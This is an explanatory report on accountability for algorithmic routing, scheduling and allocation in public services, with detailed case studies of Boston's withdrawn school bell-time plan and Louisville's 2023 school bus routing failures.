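# Accountability for algorithmic routing, scheduling and allocation in public services

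## How optimization systems decide, and what accountability asks of them

Optimization systems are computer programs that search possible plans for one that scores best on a stated goal within stated limits. Public bodies use them to route school buses, build shifts for train crews, send out ambulances, match donated organs to patients, and assign school places and jobs. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) traces the method's rise to the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union applied it to problems as different as wood production and the allocation of air forces.

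Someone who gets a long bus ride or loses a place in a queue because of an optimization system may want to know why and to have the result changed. Whether anyone has to answer that person is a question of accountability, which is hard to ask well without knowing which parts of the result come from the software and which come from the people who set it up.

### What goes into a plan

A bus planner who uses such a system must first write the problem down. The objective is the quantity the system maximizes or minimizes, such as the number of buses. A constraint is a limit that every acceptable plan must obey, such as a maximum ride time. Parameters are assumed values that the planner enters, such as the number of seconds a bus spends at a stop. When there are several goals, weights set how much each one counts relative to the others.

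People make all of these choices, including the ones that look technical. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a city that can provide transport in two ways. It can contract the service to companies, which maximize profit subject to an agreed level of access for low-income neighborhoods, or it can run the service itself and maximize access subject to a budget. Both versions take account of access and cost, but residents can end up with very different services. Doing better than a constraint requires doesn't improve a plan's score, so plans tend to settle right at the limit. If the planner caps rides at 60 minutes and minimizes the number of buses, some children will probably ride for 59 minutes.

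Somebody has to measure or guess the parameters, even though they look more like facts. If the planner assumes 20 seconds per stop and the true figure is 40, a bus with 30 stops finishes ten minutes late. A plan that meets every constraint in the software can therefore violate them in operation.

An invented example shows what a weight does. A school district is choosing among three bus plans. Plan A needs 10 buses and has a longest ride of 70 minutes, plan B needs 11 buses and has a longest ride of 55 minutes, and plan C needs 12 buses and has a longest ride of 45 minutes. The district scores each plan as the number of buses plus *w* times the longest ride in minutes, where *w* is the weight, and chooses the plan with the lowest score.

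| Weight *w* | Plan A: 10 buses, 70 min | Plan B: 11 buses, 55 min | Plan C: 12 buses, 45 min | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.50 | 13.75 | 14.25 | A |
| 0.08 | 15.60 | 15.40 | 15.60 | B |
| 0.15 | 20.50 | 19.25 | 18.75 | C |

The weight sets how much of a bus a minute off the longest ride is worth. At 0.05, a minute is worth a twentieth of a bus, so an extra bus is justified only if it saves more than 20 minutes. The eleventh bus saves only 15, so A is the best option. At 0.08, the threshold falls to 12.5 minutes. The eleventh bus meets it but the twelfth, which saves 10, does not, so B is best. At 0.15, the threshold is about 7 minutes, so C is best and the district runs all twelve buses. The best option changes from A to B at a weight of one fifteenth, about 0.067, and from B to C at 0.1.

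So a spokesman who announces that the computer found the best plan could be telling the truth about A, B or C, depending on the weight *w*. The announcement wouldn't explain why that plan was chosen, because the explanation lies in *w*, which the software did not set. Laufer and colleagues go further, arguing that almost any decision is the optimum of some problem, given a suitable objective and a narrow enough set of options. For example, swapping "minimize" for "maximize" makes the worst plan optimal.

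The three plans lie on a trade-off curve, the set of plans in which one goal can improve only if another gets worse. Some plans on this curve may never get the best weighted score, whatever the weight. Suppose plan B's longest ride were 60 minutes instead of 55. No other plan would beat it on both goals, and some parents and taxpayers might well like it as a compromise. But B would need a weight above 0.1 to beat A and below 0.067 to beat C, so it could never win. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for problems with several goals, calls such plans unsupported and notes that a weighted sum can miss them. A district that looked only at winning plans would never learn that B existed. The score also lets a gain on one goal offset any loss on another, a property that *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls "fully compensatory".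 With a low enough weight, saving one bus can justify a very long ride, unless a constraint forbids it.

A bus can visit 20 stops in more than two billion billion orders, and planners often settle for methods that find a good plan without proving that it is the best. Laufer and colleagues warn that without a stated guarantee, users may get a plan that is far from the best one and not know it.

### Plans, scores and rules

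Bus routing is an example of plan search, in which the system compares whole plans and each person's result is a by-product of the plan it selects. No part of the calculation has to concern a particular child. Shift scheduling works the same way.

A scoring system gives each person a priority score, a number that fixes their place in the order for a scarce good, and the good goes to whoever ranks highest. Sometimes the score comes from a points formula written by a committee. Sometimes it comes from a statistical model, and then the results depend heavily on the target variable, the outcome the model's builders train it to predict. Laufer and colleagues describe a well-known American program that scored some 200 million people a year to distribute health services. It predicted future health costs, not health needs. Because Black patients had historically had less access to care, the program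 recommended too few of them for help.

A fixed assignment rule follows a set procedure, without searching for the best overall plan or necessarily predicting anything. In school admissions, for example, families rank schools, the authority ranks applicants by siblings and then by distance, and a program works through the lists until the places run out. Anyone with the same lists and procedure should get the same answer, which makes rules the easiest of the three to check from outside. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) discusses one simple device, publishing cutoffs. If the last child admitted on distance lived 1.2 kilometers from the school, a family at 1.4 kilometers can see why its child was refused, and a family refused at 1.0 has grounds to complain. But a family usually sees only its own part of the assignment, and *Credibility in school choice* (2026) compares rules by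 how credible they remain under that limited view.

Public bodies often combine these methods, for instance by feeding scores into a plan search as weights.

### Why one complaint is hard to settle

Suppose the district adopts plan B, and a mother whose son rides for 55 minutes asks for a shorter ride. Her request is reasonable, and the district's data about her son are correct. But to get him to school faster, the driver must pick up another child earlier, another bus must take over his stop and run a longer route, or the district must pay for a twelfth bus. Improving one person's result usually makes someone else's worse. The official hears the appeal with the mother present, while the family that the change would affect does not know about the hearing.

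Displacement also happens when people are ranked by score. If a program has 100 places and the person ranked 101st wins an appeal, the person ranked 100th loses their place. Displacement also undermines the popular practice of telling rejected applicants what they could change to succeed next time, which researchers call recourse. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, points out that when many applicants follow this advice, the acceptance threshold can rise even if the scoring model hasn't changed, so people who followed it can still be rejected. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) reports the same problem where several providers with limited capacity serve the same applicants.

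A second obstacle is that the district's score records only the number of buses and the longest ride, so every plan with 11 buses and a 55-minute longest ride ties with plan B, no matter which child has that ride. An accident of the software may break the tie. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school with three free places and five applicants, including twins who would enroll only together. Four selections fill all three places, and a lottery over those four could give every child the same 60% chance. On their default settings, two leading commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, always selected the three other children over the twins, whatever order the researchers entered the applicants in.

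When there are many people to choose from, ties between possible selections are common. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) count over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants, all equally good if the goal is simply to pick qualified people. The usual practice of taking the ten highest scores hides these ties, because scores rank people strictly even when the differences between them mean little.

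Demeulemeester and colleagues also supply a test for complaints. The test is to solve the problem again with the complainant's result forced to the opposite value, which takes one extra run per person. If the best achievable score gets worse, the refusal followed from the stated goals and limits. If the score stays the same, the complainant lost a tie, and the public body could have said yes without doing worse on its own objective. The test does not settle who should lose instead. For people who appear in some of the best solutions but not others, Demeulemeester and colleagues think fairness requires a lottery.

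### Explanation, contestability and audit

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional body or, less formally, the public. Under this definition, an agency that posted its source code but took no questions would be transparent but not accountable. Publication alone is not enough, because a published document may never reach anyone with the power to question it.

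An explanation is an account of why the system produced a plan or result, either for everyone affected or for one person. For the invented district, the general explanation would give the objective, the constraints, the weight, the main parameters and the plans the district rejected. The table above would supply much of this. An explanation for one person is often a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for that person to get another result. "Had you lived 300 meters closer, your daughter would have had the place" is useful under an assignment rule. In a plan search, the informative counterfactual may have nothing to do with the person: had the weight been above 0.1, no child would have ridden longer than 45 minutes. Explanation techniques from machine learning do not automatically carry over to optimization. In *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical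 Optimization*, Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025) argue that methods which ignore the structure of an optimization problem explain it unreliably, and they tested an alternative on problems that include vehicle routing.

Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a result and have it changed. Some philosophers and computer scientists use the word more narrowly. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) ties it to evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contesting a decision, which means claiming that it is wrong, from seeking recourse, which means accepting it and trying to change the facts. They find that standard explanations, including counterfactuals, give weak grounds for reversing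 a decision. They find stronger grounds in wrong data about the person, relevant facts that the system left out, and conflicting predictions from equally well-supported models.

Their account fits loans and accusations of cheating, where reversing one decision need not take anything from anyone else. It fits scarce places less well, because the next person in line may have the same evidence. It also deliberately leaves the decision-maker's own values unchallenged, and these are often what people object to in a plan search. The mother in the example can find no error. She objects to a weight of 0.08, as does every family on a long route. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI, and separates individual from collective challenges, and courts from other channels. A dispute over a weight is a collective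 challenge, and an appeals desk that handles one child at a time will struggle with it.

An audit is an examination of a system's rules, data or results by someone other than those who run it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines it more strictly as a systematic and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set in advance. Few so-called audits would meet these criteria. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor. The requirement for a standard is particularly hard to meet here. An auditor can compare the assumed 20 seconds per stop with the time buses actually take, and can confirm that B wins at 0.08, but has no professional standard for judging whether the weight should be 0.08.

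That judgement falls to whoever holds political authority, which for a school district may be an elected board. The district's staff owe the board an account of the goals and weights they used, and the board answers to voters. The public body owes the people affected an explanation and a way to object. If a dispute reaches court, the body owes the judge its reasons and records, and the court can impose a remedy. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public to Bovens's actor and forum, with courts often acting as arbiters between them.

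The vendor owes its duties mainly to its customer, and the contract determines their extent. In Canada's federal government, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes a senior official in the department responsible for explanations and recourse. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to test it and to bring in outside auditors. These requirements apply whether or not the software counts as AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they cover rule-based systems that replace or assist human judgment, but not programs that merely apply a clear legal criterion such as a minimum age.

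Without such terms, a public body may have to answer for software it cannot inspect. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a related difficulty with language models from outside suppliers. The audit relies on the assumption that whoever explains the system also decides when it changes, but the supplier can alter the model and make a sound audit out of date. Bovens calls the wider issue the problem of many hands. Courts often deal with it by holding the organization responsible as a whole, so they don't have to work out whether a bad assumption came from the vendor, an analyst or the director.

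### How the cases were chosen

The following cases concern school buses in Boston and Louisville, Dutch train crews, emergency services in London and New York, kidney allocation in the United States, liver allocation in Britain, school places in Gothenburg and teaching posts in Italy. Each drew a public challenge that left enough evidence to reconstruct it. Because the cases were selected this way, they cannot show how often such systems fail. They would not include a system that ran well for twenty years, or one that ran badly among people who had no union, lawyer or newspaper to take up their complaint. Counting successes and failures across so few disputes also cannot show how the systems compare with human planners, whose bus routes and rosters drew complaints too. The cases can show how particular disputes arose, what information people needed to press them, and which challenges changed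 a result.

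## Boston: school start times chosen by computer

On December 6, 2017, the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for a policy of using software to help set the start time, or bell time, of every public school in the city. The district announced the new times the next day and withdrew them about two weeks later. The researchers behind the plan had also written a program that routed the city's school buses, and the district kept using it.

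The old bell times dated from 1990, when the city divided its schools into three tiers that started at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three schools in a morning. Schools were supposed to rotate between tiers every five years, but nobody enforced the rotation, according to *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019). By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although American pediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. According to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*, 30% of Black students started before 8:00, against 10% of white students. Transport took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget, and ten employees spent thousands of hours drawing the routes by hand. The district held a competition for a better method. Dimitris Bertsimas, an MIT professor, won it with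 two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

### From bus stops to bell times

The team's program first assigns every child to a bus stop. Each child has a list of permitted stops within walking limits, and a child with special needs may have only one, at the front door. The program chooses stops from these lists to minimize the number of stops plus the total walking distance multiplied by a weight.

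It then builds bus trips for each school separately. Starting from a random stop, it keeps inserting whichever stop adds the least time, until the bus is full or the trip reaches the maximum ride time, which in Boston was an hour. Repeating this from many random stops produces many possible trips. A solver then picks a set of trips that covers every stop while minimizing a combination of the number of trips and the minutes that children spend on board.

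The program produces several sets of routes for each school by varying the relative weight of trips and minutes. Some sets use fewer buses but have longer rides, and others do the reverse. It then selects one set per school for the whole district at once, to minimize the total number of buses. Most of the improvement comes from this joint selection. The routes that need the fewest buses for one school may finish too late for those buses to serve a second school, while shorter routes that need slightly more buses would leave them time to do so. On artificial districts, choosing from two sets of routes per school instead of one cut the number of buses by 20%. Finally, the program gives each bus its itinerary for the day.

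Bell times determine which trips a single bus can combine, so changing them changes the routes. The district's head of operations put the number of possible combinations of times at 1.8 octodecillion, too many to recompute the routes for each one. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore used a proxy for transport cost. For any two schools and any two start times, it measures how easily buses could go from one school's trips to the other's. This cost is most negative when a bus can begin its second trip immediately, and it rises to zero as the gap between trips grows towards a cutoff.

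The district's other goals also become costs. A high school that starts at 7:30 incurs a penalty, for example, and so does an elementary school that ends after 4:00 p.m. The program looks for the bell times that minimize a weighted sum,

*w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*C*ₙ

where each *C* is the total cost under one goal and each *w* is its weight. It does this by local search. It takes some initial set of times, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for those schools while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. Running the search again from other starting points guards against a poor result. When it stops, no small group of schools can move and improve the score, but there may still be a better plan in which many schools move together.

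### What the district got

The routing program needed 530 buses to cover the city, compared with 650 for the manual routes. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year, to ease the transition. Bertsimas and colleagues put the saving at about $5 million and report that the average ride stayed near 23 minutes. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* gives the district's own estimate as $3 million to $5 million, a figure that is hard to determine because enrollment and needs changed at the same time.

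For bell times, the team could show the district the trade-off between the number of buses and the satisfaction of parents and staff, which the district had never been able to quantify before. Satisfaction came from a survey in which people rated start times between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7, with parents counting twice as much as staff. Even a slight improvement was expensive, since each extra point could take dozens of buses and tens of millions of dollars. Parents at the same school also disagreed with each other. The district concluded that average satisfaction was not a very meaningful goal, because any time at any school would have both supporters and critics.

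The district turned to broader aims from its consultations. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary students to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education students, and savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted these benefits shared equitably. When the team tried only to minimize the number of buses, it found bell times that needed just 450. The district chose a plan that gave up some of that saving for the other aims.

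The plan would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students dismissed after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. Estimated savings range from $12 million to $18 million a year. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, gives the racial breakdown in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay for The Regulatory Review. Under the existing schedule, white students were the only group whose most common start time was in the popular slot between 8:00 and 9:00, and only 39% of them had it. The plan would have given it to about 54% of students in every major group.

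To achieve this, 105 of the 125 schools (84%) had to change their start times. The median change was an hour, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later account of the project.

### What families knew, and when

The district held 17 community meetings, ran a website and received more than 10,000 survey responses. But schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. The team added three imaginary parents with average opinions to every school, so the formula pulled the scores of schools with few responses towards the city average. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could not establish whether households at different income levels wanted different times for their younger children because of their work schedules, a gap that became important within days of the announcement.

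Families also did not know what the policy meant for their own school. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a slide presentation to the committee on November 15, included a section on trade-offs and priorities. The committee approved the policy three weeks later. Officials planned to disclose the hours of individual schools only after the vote, according to The Boston Globe's *Boston School Committee approves new start times* (2017). Before the vote, parents had rated start times in the abstract but had not compared whole schedules and the cost of each.

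WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* reports that under the new schedule, seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, and five would open at least two hours later. The Mendell Elementary School in Roxbury would let children out at 1:55 instead of 4:10. The Henderson School, which teaches children with special medical and behavioral needs alongside everyone else, would start at 7:15 instead of 8:30. The family of one Henderson pupil, a three-year-old who traveled with a walker, a feeding tube and a nurse, already needed almost two hours to leave the house.

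The Henderson parents were baffled, because the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, and most of the parents had said in the survey that they wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30. The team's technical appendix suggests how this could happen. It describes the priority for special education as a preference score for the schools concerned, weighted by the number of such students. The priority was therefore only one term in the weighted sum. Keeping the promise would have required a constraint, such as a rule that the Henderson cannot start before 8:00.

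On its website, the district suggested after-school programs, letters to employers and, as a last resort, a transfer to another school, but did not offer to reconsider any school's start time.

### The protest

A petition gathered more than 4,500 signatures in its first weekend and eventually more than 8,000. WGBH's *parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reported that more than 80 people signed up to object at the committee's next meeting, on December 13. Some carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets." The superintendent, Tommy Chang, told them that the goal had been "the most equitable decisions for the entire school system" (quoted in Chakrabarti and Bruzek, 2017). Five city councilors asked for a delay. The council's president, Michelle Wu, later the mayor, also opposed the plan.

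In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other groups disputed the claim that the plan was equitable. They supported later starts for high schools but wrote that the district's equity analysis showed only that the changes were spread evenly across racial groups. Parents of color more often have low-wage jobs with little flexibility, so a school day that ends at 1:15 or 1:55 is harder for them to manage, and they have less money for after-school care. The groups calculated that the plan would give more than two thirds of Black and Latino elementary students, and almost 80% of Asian ones, start times before 8:00 or after 9:00.

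This is compatible with 54% of every group getting the popular slot, because the district's figure covered students of all ages. High schools were moving to mid-morning start times and many elementary schools were moving away from them. The average across all grades could therefore improve for every racial group while a large majority of young children in some of those groups got times that few parents wanted.

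On December 22 the district announced that it would not make the changes. In a second joint statement, the civil rights groups welcomed the delay and asked for a fuller equity assessment that considered families' economic circumstances, and for a proper consultation plan. At first the district said the withdrawal would give it time to adjust the weights and constraints, but two years later no comparable overhaul had followed.

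### Why the plan failed

Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab was at first a critic of the plan, and co-signed a newspaper article blaming city officials that appeared the day the plan was withdrawn. He later met the researchers, who showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, though only about 15% of families in the school system are. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito concludes that the main failure was poor explanation. He thinks people would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole if they had understood what the algorithm was optimizing for. The Boston Globe later published a simulator that let readers trade cost, parents' preferences and student health against one another, and Ito wishes it had been available to families from the start.

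His prediction looks too optimistic. The civil rights groups knew the main goals and shared the one about teenagers' sleep, but still opposed the plan. WBUR found that many parents felt the same way. His point about the hidden trade-offs is better supported. Bertsimas and colleagues found that Boston could reduce both early high school starts and late elementary dismissals at little or no cost. The chosen plan did this and also saved at least $12 million a year. The district could perhaps have spent some of that money on extra buses so that fewer elementary schools had to start at 7:15. Parents who suspected that their children's start times had been set to cut the budget could not find out how far they were right.

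Goodman doubts that explanation would have been enough. She would have let families try out a draft of the model, and she proposes a "due process tool" that would show how changing the result for one person or neighborhood affects everyone else and the trade-off curve. The competition did not require such a tool, so the winners had no reason to build one.

The team's method would suit the kind of test that Demeulemeester and colleagues propose for complaints. An analyst could fix the Henderson at 8:30, run the search again, and see roughly how many buses this would take and which schools would have to move instead. The answer would be approximate, because a second run of the local search might do better than the first by luck. The tool would also make the conflict between schools more visible. With 105 schools changing their times, dozens might have asked for exceptions, and the city would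 still have needed someone with the authority to choose among them.

Goodman also raises the possibility that the district gave too little weight to stability. The technical appendix lists a penalty for moving a school away from its current time among the goals that the team explored with the district, but stability was not among the main aims that came out of the consultation. Ito notes that the team could also have added limits on extreme results, such as dismissals at 1:30. Capping each school's change at one hour would have ruled out all 22 of the two-hour shifts. Goodman thinks that more stability would have meant less equity, which is plausible because the existing times were unequal, but how much less is unclear. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated how many more buses it would take to satisfy parents' preferences, but made no such estimate for stability.

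Bertsimas stressed redistribution. He said that those who favored the status quo had the most to lose, and that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." The photograph and Ito's guess that satisfied families paid less attention both fit this view. But the explanation is too favorable to the plan's designers, because it treats objections as self-interest. The NAACP was not defending the good start times of white families, and the Mendell parents faced thousands of dollars in childcare costs, which the plan's goals did not include.

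Of these explanations, the size of the changes has the most support. Parents, councilors and civil rights groups disagreed about much else, but all objected to how the plan would change younger children's days. The later account of the project also attributes the opposition to the size of the changes. A single case cannot show that a plan with smaller changes would have passed.

### Why the routes survived

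The new bus routes came from the same team and also affected thousands of families, but they caused no comparable revolt. The average ride got no longer, and the district made less than half of the bus cuts that the program had shown to be possible. Some rides may have become longer, but a family with a worse route had a smaller grievance than one whose school day had moved by two hours.

Routes are also easier to correct than start times. Route Fifty reports that the district ran the program each summer to produce a master schedule, which staff then changed by hand during the year. Staff can often move a stop by changing one bus's trip, but changing a school's start time affects every family there and may disrupt the buses it shares with other schools.

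The work spread beyond Boston. Bertsimas's company, Dynamic Ideas, was soon in talks with almost 30 districts, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. Former Boston officials later worked at AlphaRoute, the company that planned Louisville's routes.

### Late buses in 2026

Boston has since changed some bell times by more conventional means. The City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement* (2025) says that reforms since 2022 include moving almost all schools to start times of 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same three used in 1990. Keeping to three start times may require few extra buses. In the MIT team's simulations, carefully choosing which schools had which start time saved 11%, and allowing more start times in the middle of the morning saved only another 1% to 2%.

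The public argument is now about whether buses run on time. The team had assumed fixed travel times and allowed for traffic by scheduling buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school. It warned that no estimate could make every bus punctual. In March 2025, 94% of morning buses were on time, the best month since the pandemic began. A year later, the city council held an emergency hearing on late and missing buses. GBH (2026) reported that an average of 93% of morning buses and 88% of afternoon buses were on time that month, rates the district's transport director called historically high. Parents described missed lessons, lost working hours and emergency carpools. Officials blamed driver shortages, mechanical problems and snow, so the delays are not evidence against the routing method.

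The contract with the bus operator, Transdev, requires 95% of buses to be on time and lets the district charge $500 whenever a bus fails to appear or is more than an hour late for a pickup. According to WBUR's *Boston school bus vendor hit with nearly $70K fine* (2026), the district could have collected $1.5 million in these penalties for September to mid-March, but it imposed none until March. It then charged $105,000 for March and $69,500 for April, equivalent to 210 and 139 trips at $500 each.

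Neither measure deals well with a bus that is moderately late every day. Dorchester Reporter's *LATE BUSES, LOST TIME* (2026) carries WBUR's analysis of records it obtained through a public records request. One bus to the Curley School was late more than 150 times in the last school year, and its riders lost up to 1,933 minutes of class. If lateness were spread evenly, a 94% on-time average would make each bus late about 11 times in a 180-day year. The Curley bus's delays averaged less than 13 minutes, far below the hour that triggers a penalty. One father spent the first three or four months of that year going back and forth with school officials about his daughter's late bus to the same school, and said the following year had started no better.

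## Louisville: bus routes that could not be driven on time

On August 9, 2023, the first day of school in Louisville, Kentucky, about two thirds of the morning bus arrivals recorded by GPS came after the opening bell. Some children did not get home until nearly 10 p.m., WDRB reported. The district then closed its schools for a week or more. The bell times and routes came from AlphaRoute, the trading name of Bertsimas's company, Dynamic Ideas. Unlike Boston, Louisville put its new bell times into effect, and its school board then paid an outside firm to find out what had gone wrong.

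Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* came out in March 2024. It cost $224,913, according to WHAS11. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the firm's consultants held 101 interviews, mostly with staff of the district, Jefferson County Public Schools. They also received 109 responses to an anonymous survey of principals, watched buses at 32 schools, and requested data and documents, starting with a list of 55 items. District staff had kept few notes of meetings or of their reasons for decisions, so parts of the report rely on memory. A few interviewees worried about retaliation if colleagues learned what they had said.

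### Seconds at a stop

AlphaRoute sent the district a spreadsheet of questions about its objectives, limits and assumed values. A district official put a question mark after three of the answers, probably because the official did not know what figures the district was using. AlphaRoute later noted different values for several parameters and limits.

| Parameter or limit | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later note |
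|---|---|---|
| Time per stop | 60 seconds? | 30 seconds |
| Time per student boarding or leaving | 10 seconds? | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | 15–20 minutes? | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the dismissal bell | Ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes was once the target, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet students |
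| Middle school students per bus | 66, ideally fewer | 60 |
| High school students per bus | 66, ideally fewer | 55 |

The lower passenger limits made it harder to plan routes that used few buses. Prismatic Services found that all the other changes made this easier, but probably also made the routes harder to drive on time.

Suppose a bus makes 12 stops and picks up 40 students. With the district's values, it spends 12 × 60 + 40 × 10 = 1,120 seconds at stops, or 18 minutes 40 seconds. AlphaRoute's values halve that to 9 minutes 20 seconds. If the plan uses AlphaRoute's values and the district's guesses are right, the bus finishes its first run 9 minutes 20 seconds behind schedule. A bus due 5 minutes before the bell would then arrive about 4 minutes after it. If the bus makes up no time, it is 28 minutes behind after three such runs, and children at the third school arrive 23 minutes after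 the bell. In January 2024, 382 of the district's 554 morning buses had three or more runs.

In the GPS records from August 9, 45% of arrivals were late at schools that opened at 7:40, 74% at those that opened at 8:40, and 82% at those that opened at 9:40. Some of the late arrivals may be errors, because the district had not set up the GPS software properly. Delays that carry over from one run to the next would produce this rise, but short stopping times are only one possible source of delay. The audit does not establish that the final routes used the values in AlphaRoute's notes. It also cites no measurement of how long Louisville's buses spent at stops, so the true figure could be near either guess. The smaller margin before the bell, 5 minutes compared with Boston's 10 or 15, mattered whichever guess was right.

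AlphaRoute also had to turn the district's wishes into an objective. The district had asked for more "overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", and its examples were later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note reads "reduce bus count" and adds some instructions about which schools should start when. The auditors object that this ignored crowding and long rides. They are right about the rides but too harsh about crowding, since AlphaRoute had lowered the number of older students per bus.

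Some of the answers were policy decisions about who should bear the inconvenience. The district wrote that students at magnet schools, which offer special programs and draw from a wide area, could have the least desirable start times "since this is by choice". Their limit on ride time was also the longest.

### An exception without a limit

The auditors thought the most damage came from the question of how early a bus could drop children off before school and how late it could collect them afterwards. In one set of answers, the district gave 40 minutes for both. Some staff believed they had told AlphaRoute that this was only for exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute's draft of January 2023 treated it as generally acceptable.

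A limit of 40 minutes allows every bus in the city to come 40 minutes after dismissal, not just an exceptional few, though both sides may have thought they had been clear. To make such pickups rare, the planners would have needed a second rule, such as a cap on late runs or a penalty for each minute that children wait. Without one, a program that minimizes the number of buses will use the allowance wherever that saves a bus.

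When the auditors counted which buses served which dismissal times in the finished plan, they found 335 cases, out of 1,429, in which one bus had to collect children from two or more schools that let out at the same minute. One bus had five such schools. Such a bus will be late to the second school even if its driver keeps to schedule, and teachers have to stay behind to supervise the children. None of the seven comparison districts that answered the auditors' questions allowed a bus to come more than 15 minutes after dismissal. Louisville's plan for the previous year had already allowed pickups up to 55 minutes after dismissal, but the share of principals who said that some buses were typically missing at dismissal rose from 77% for that year to 95% in December 2023.

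### Planning for riders who did not ride

The district gave AlphaRoute a list of students who were eligible for a bus, with no estimate of how many would use one. The district counted actual riders only in a yearly count that the state required, and one leader told the auditors that the district relied on "gut feeling". AlphaRoute asked for ridership data in June 2023, after the bell times had been set.

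About 62,700 students were eligible to ride the bus. According to state figures, about 50,300 rode daily in 2022–23, and drivers counted about 51,100 on morning buses in December 2023. So about one eligible student in five was probably not riding, and the district was sending buses with seats for them. Districts with good records assign more students to a bus than it can hold. Prismatic Services cites one district that may assign 150 students to a high school run because only a fraction ever ride. By doing the same, Louisville could perhaps have used fewer buses, or allowed more time per run, without changing anything else in the plan.

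### Three reforms on one morning

The routes were one of three changes that began on August 9. The most important for many families was a new school choice plan. It gave students in west Louisville the option of a school near home, after decades in which the district had sent many of them across the county. In 2020, staff had told the board that 94% of students of color had to leave their community for school, compared with 6% of white students. The plan also let current students stay at their old schools until they moved up to middle or high school, so buses would have to serve two sets of boundaries for several years. The second change, new bell times, was meant to save buses and let teenagers sleep later. The new routes had to accommodate both changes with fewer drivers. The district had ended the previous year with 731 routes, and the routing plan AlphaRoute delivered in July used 567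 buses.

The district originally planned to change the bell times of a small number of schools in August 2022, but dropped the idea in favor of a full launch a year later. A trial would probably have exposed the late pickups while only a few schools were affected, and it might have shown whether the stopping times were realistic.

Almost nobody who ran the buses took part in the planning. The transportation director asked to join and was refused. The district's chief operations officer at the time said he was not allowed to invite the director to planning meetings with the superintendent. Staff gave the auditors various reasons for the exclusion: the director was fairly new, the department's specialists lacked experience, or they would not be objective. The department's staff had more than 100 years of combined experience. AlphaRoute dealt mainly with the head of the district's mapping office,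 who had once worked in transportation, and a retired chief of staff who had come back as a consultant.

The routes that the department's coordinators saw in mid-July were very different from those of previous years. Between half and 70% of bus runs had probably used depots, where children changed from a neighborhood bus to a school bus. Under the new plan, fewer than 20% did. The auditors estimate that as many as 90% of the morning runs had no matching afternoon run, so a child might have a different bus and driver each way. AlphaRoute said that this reduced the number of buses by about 10%, but offered no evidence. The district's buses drove 45% more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, with the same number of school days. The two sets of boundaries account for some of the increase. The use of fewer buses may help explain the rest, because each bus may have to go much farther.

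### What the board saw

Between 2021 and 2023, presentations to the board on buses and bell times covered the driver shortage, the goals of the reform and the benefits of sleep, including 185 pages of research on later starts for adolescents. Staff told members that the district transported 70% of its students, but the auditors found no statistical basis for that figure. Staff also said that the district's consultants considered its system the most complicated in America, and the auditors did not agree. In February 2023, AlphaRoute told the board that its algorithms and mathematical modeling had produced the proposed bell times, using parameters set with the district. The board approved the bell times a month later.

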